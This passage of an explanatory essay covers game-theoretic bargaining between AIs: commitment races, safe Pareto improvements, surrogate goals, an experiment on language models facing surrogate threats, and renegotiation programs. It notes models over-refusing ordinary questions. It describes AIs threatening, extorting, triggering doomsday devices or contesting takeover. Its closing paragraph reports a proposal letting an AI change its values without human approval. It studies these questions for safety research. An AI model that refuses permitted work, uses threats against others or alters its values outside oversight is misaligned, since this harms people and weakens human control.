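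This would give A and B a reason to be easy to read, but each would be rewarding the other for adopting its own rule. A's program would offer B the full 0.618 for following the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and B's would offer A the full 0.577 for following the Nash solution. A critic of the proposal replied that whether an agent does better by shaping an opponent's incentives or by adapting to the opponent's depends on what it believes about others before it meets them. But the critic thought agents could make many practical improvements, because real agents think in partly predictable ways.

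### Could advanced AIs avoid the race?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that superintelligent AIs do not need to rush to commit. It is mainly about AIs that learn of each other's commitments by running simulations, but the reasoning also applies to AIs that are about to exchange code. An AI has to commit before it reads the other's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too complex for the other to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, so both AIs can think carefully and commit before reading each other's code. Each knows that the other will also have committed by then, so neither can expect a greedy demand to make the other give way.

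The post suggests a way to limit the damage if the demands still overlap. Suppose each AI demands 51% of a pie. Each has committed to destroy anything over 49% that the other takes, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%, so they destroy 6% of the pie instead of all of it. The additional punishment is meant to deter greed. Without it, an AI could demand 70%, hoping its opponent asks for only 30%, and still get 49% if it was wrong.

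The author soon became less confident, because an AI might imagine its opponent accurately enough to learn of the opponent's commitment before making its own. A few days after publishing the post, the author conceded a possibly fatal flaw. An AI could add an exception to its policy and give way to any opponent that had committed before it could have known about the exception. This would avoid fights with such opponents and wouldn't seem to encourage them, since they couldn't have been responding to the exception. But if AIs generally made this exception, committing early and without thinking would benefit them after all. The author still thinks the punishment scheme might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

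The incentive to race to commit also depends on which opponents an AI expects. In later comments, Kokotajlo argued that aggressive commitments work against agents that give way, but mostly lead to damaging fights if many agents have defences against exploitation. He also suggested that an AI could put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found a good bargaining policy. He expects advanced AIs to manage these problems better than humans do, though he isn't confident enough to stop working on them. An AI deciding whether to commit early would have to estimate how many of its future opponents will give way before it had read their code.

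## Reducing the cost of disagreement without agreeing on weights

Agents that can't agree on merger weights may still be able to reduce what they lose by it. In the earlier war example, the paperclip AI would win with 60% probability, but fighting would destroy a fifth of the universe, so war was worth 48% of the universe to the paperclip AI and 32% to the thumbtack AI. If their talks failed, they could simulate the war instead of fighting it and give everything to the simulated winner. The paperclip AI would then expect 60% and the thumbtack AI 40%.

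Replacing the war with a simulation is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves none worse off, whatever strategies they started with. The AIs don't have to agree on a fair division first, but the change is safe only if they keep bargaining as if failure meant a real war. Suppose they would otherwise have split the universe evenly. If the paperclip AI expected to get 60% from the simulation, it would reject an even split, and the thumbtack AI would lose 10 percentage points.

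### Sending leaders instead of armies

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) gave the first formal account of the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative. A representative can demand the desert or refrain, and can send an army or only the country's leader. Sending an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so both representatives will send one. If both also demand the desert, the countries go to war, which is worth −3 to each.

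The countries could jointly tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to score a clash between leaders as −3, as if it were a war. The representatives would then face the same choices and scores as before, so they should make the same decisions. Without the second instruction, both representatives would demand the desert every time, because a clash between leaders is harmless, and a country that would have won the desert under the old instructions would do worse. The table shows what the countries actually get when they give both instructions.

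| What the representatives do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs with leaders only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

This argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Nobody has to predict how often they would clash. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this reasoning to anyone who chooses which game others will play, so a designer might use it to compare negotiation procedures.

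Each country must make its new instructions conditional on the other's, because a country without an army would be defenceless against one that kept its own. It also needs to know that the other representative really scores a harmless clash as a war. AIs with readable code could check this. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, note that such transparency seems unattainable when the decisions happen in people's minds, and offer an alternative. The players promise to produce a particular outcome for each possible pair of announced moves, then announce their moves, which have no effect in themselves. Anyone can check afterwards whether they kept the promise.

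In later work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players promise payments. In their version of Chicken, a crash is worth −9 to each driver. If one driver dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never do this alone, but the pair can promise to use that outcome and share the 8. They can then replace each payoff x with x/2 + 2.5. A crash is now worth −2 to each driver, a lone swerver gets 3, and two swervers get 4 each. The structure of the game hasn't changed, so the drivers can accept the new version even if each expects the other to swerve.

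### Surrogate goals

An agent can also protect itself by adopting a surrogate goal, which gives threats a harmless target. In an earlier example, B could threaten to reduce A's payoff from 0 to −0.5 by giving up 0.1 of its own payoff, and under the Nash solution this threat lowered A's share of the deal to 0.461. Suppose A comes to dislike B destroying some of B's own resources as much as it dislikes the attack. B can then get the same deal by threatening to destroy resources worth 0.1. If the talks fail and B carries out this threat, A loses nothing under its original goal. But the merger weights stay the same, so B can still extort A.

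According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017. A surrogate goal works only if B believes A has it, and readable code could help convince B. B also needs a reason to switch targets. If A dislikes both threats equally and they require the same resources from B, B might as well threaten the original goal. To give B a reason to switch, A could care slightly more about the surrogate or give in to ordinary threats slightly less often. But an opponent that didn't notice the surrogate goal would then meet more resistance to its ordinary threats, and might carry them out.

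Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can behave this way. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate one. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a place in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The aim was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it would normally give in to the ordinary one. The researchers sampled each decision 20 times and compared four methods:

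1. Prompting: the model reads an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning: further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
3. Three steps: one prompt asks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, a second asks the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and a third asks for a response to the rewritten scenario without mentioning surrogate goals.
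4. Three steps with a trained translator: the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method was a close second, and prompting was much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, which left usable three-step results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

A model with a surrogate goal should otherwise behave as before. To test this, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most roughly 1–5%, depending on the model. Prompting changed them by a little over 5% if the model reasoned in writing before answering, and by more than 10% if it didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently mostly because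 the model refused more questions.

These models are now old, and newer ones might need only a simple prompt. But the experiment tested only half of the idea. The models could only give in or refuse, and no opponent had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threat. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones until the researchers told them not to.

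### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume the two sides can coordinate on new instructions. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether agents that choose their programs separately would each want a safe Pareto improvement. They use the scheduling game, in which each player values a meeting at 3 in its favourite slot (slot 1 for player 1, slot 2 for player 2) and at 1 in any other.

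Programs that read each other can still clash in this game, because each player may insist on its favourite slot in the hope that the other's program will give way. Insisting is worth 3 if the other program gives way and 0 if it doesn't, while any other program gets at most 1. A player therefore does best by insisting if it thinks the chance of success is above a third, and if both players think this, both get 0.

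A renegotiation program keeps the player's original program as its default and adds a way out of such clashes. It runs as follows:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default against it and stop.
2. If it is, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Look up the outcome that each program proposes in place of that result. A proposal must leave neither player worse off.
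4. If the two proposals match, carry out this player's part of the proposed outcome.
5. If they don't match, do what the default would have done.

If each default sticks to its player's favourite slot, both players get 0 in step 2. If both programs propose slot 3 after a clash, the players meet in that slot and get 1 each. A player whose default would have won its favourite slot still gets it, because no proposal can improve on an efficient outcome without making a player worse off.

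DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player, given its own beliefs, expects to do at least as well with a renegotiation program as with its default alone. Their main assumption is that the other side doesn't punish willingness to renegotiate, meaning that if the two programs don't end up renegotiating, each treats the other as it would have treated the other's default. Without this assumption, a player might fear that an opponent would see its offer as weakness and insist on a better slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues find such punishment implausible because a renegotiation program treats an opponent that won't renegotiate exactly as its default would.

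But the players may still disagree about what to propose. Slot 1 and slot 2 both improve on a clash, so player 1 could propose slot 1 while player 2 proposes slot 2. The proposals wouldn't match, and each player would get 0.

### The lowest payoff on the frontier

To get around this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on. Player 1 might accept slot 1 and every feasible outcome that gives neither player more than slot 1 does, while player 2 does the same with slot 2. The best outcome in both sets is worth 1 to each player. If player 2 had also been willing to accept slot 1, player 1 would still have got 3, so player 1 loses nothing by including the worse outcomes.

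The main theorem concerns each player's lowest payoff on the Pareto frontier, which is what it gets from the efficient outcome it likes least. For player 1 this is slot 2, and for player 2 it is slot 1, so the lowest frontier payoff is 1 for each. Take any program that might leave a player with less than this. Under the paper's assumptions, the player likes a modified version of the program at least as well. If both players use their modified versions, each gets at least its lowest frontier payoff. (Since the theorem says only "at least as well", the players must also choose the more accommodating program when they are otherwise indifferent.)

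The modification adds outcomes to a player's set when the player would otherwise do too badly. After a clash worth 0 to each, player 1 adds the outcomes that give player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. These are no better for player 2 than giving way completely and accepting slot 1, so they give player 2 no reason to bargain harder. Player 2 adds the corresponding outcomes to its own set, and the two sets now overlap at the outcome worth 1 to each player.

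The additions have to depend on the other player's program. If player 1 always included the outcome worth 1 each, the rule might pick it even when player 2 would have accepted something better for player 1. The theorem also assumes that player 1 doesn't expect punishment for the additions, meaning that player 1 expects player 2's program either to ignore them or to accept some of them.

In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton compare this to Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal for agents with different ideas of fairness. That proposal secures the same minimum if everyone follows it, but Yudkowsky didn't prove that each agent would want to.

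No better guarantee is possible in general, even if the players renegotiate over many rounds and each round must improve on the last. Suppose each player believes that the other will offer a little more in every round and almost everything by the end. Each then does best by conceding very little. They make progress in every round but may finish barely above 1 each. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would have been worth 2 to each.

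### What the guarantee is worth in a merger

In the running example, A's least favourite efficient outcome is (0, 1) and B's is (1, 0). The guaranteed pair is therefore (0, 0), which is what A and B would get if they didn't merge. The guarantee helps only if a breakdown would leave them worse off than (0, 0). For example, if both agents have prepared attacks that would leave each with −0.5, renegotiation can raise each agent's payoff to at least 0.

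The theorem applies to conflicts that are worse for both sides than total surrender. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, where each side would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. In the war between the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI, each AI's lowest frontier payoff is 0, the result of surrendering the whole universe, and both expect much more than that from fighting. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that they will simulate the war, even though both would gain from doing so.

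The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda describes a case close to a merger, in which two agents, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share, and B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Renegotiation programs could keep both demands but replace the doomsday device with a contest in which each agent tries to take over. Both would be better off, but they still wouldn't have agreed on the successor's values.

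### When an improvement stops being safe

Agents can also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Macé and colleagues describe two sides that both prefer a lottery to a war but insist on different odds. The paperclip AI might accept only a 60–40 lottery, and the thumbtack AI only a 50–50 one. If neither gives way, they fight, even though both would prefer either lottery.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a player can still benefit by accepting whatever improvement the other side demands, provided that no further safe improvement is possible. But a player that expects its opponent to accept any such demand has an incentive to demand the improvement it likes best. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of improvement on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing payments between the players made improvements much more common, but also tended to make bargaining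 over them harder, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

A second danger is that agents may demand more once conflict becomes less harmful. In the earlier example, two AIs could each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource, and both got nothing if both did so. Each locked in its demand 20% of the time. Suppose an improvement lets each keep 30% after such a clash. In the new equilibrium, each locks in half the time, so clashes rise from 4% to 25% of cases and each AI's average share falls from 48% to 45%. Both AIs would have gained from the improvement if they had kept locking in only 20% of the time.

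An agent may therefore agree to an improvement only if the other side's demands don't rise as a result. The agenda gives two ways to make this precise. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if its opponent refused to take part in the improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as if it had known in advance that its opponent would refuse. For example, an agent might demand 60% from every opponent, whether or not they take part, but only because it expected its current opponent to take part. If it had known that this opponent would refuse, it would have demanded 50%. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence, and researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

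To check either condition, an agent has to know what its opponent would have done in other circumstances. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents can verify exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. But simulating B's program has the same limit here as it had for judging threats. If B's designers programmed it to make a high demand because they expected others to renegotiate, it would make that demand in A's simulation even against an opponent that refuses to renegotiate.

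The theorem also assumes that agents commit independently of each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without this assumption, but the Center hasn't fully checked what happens when one agent can commit first and influence the other's choice.

The assumption about punishment may also be weaker than it looks. An agent might simply bargain harder against any opponent that uses safe Pareto improvements at all. The agenda identifies a flaw in the program that uses sets of acceptable outcomes. That program offers its fallback to any opponent with the same type of program, however aggressively the opponent bargains, so the opponent has little to lose by demanding more. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's demands seems likely to fix this, but the fix still needs formal confirmation.

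Even before they meet, agents could also lose the chance to use these methods. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so an AI that locks in a demand early might be unable to add a surrogate goal later. Developers could cause a similar problem by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception that would let an AI adopt one without approval when it cannot consult a human.
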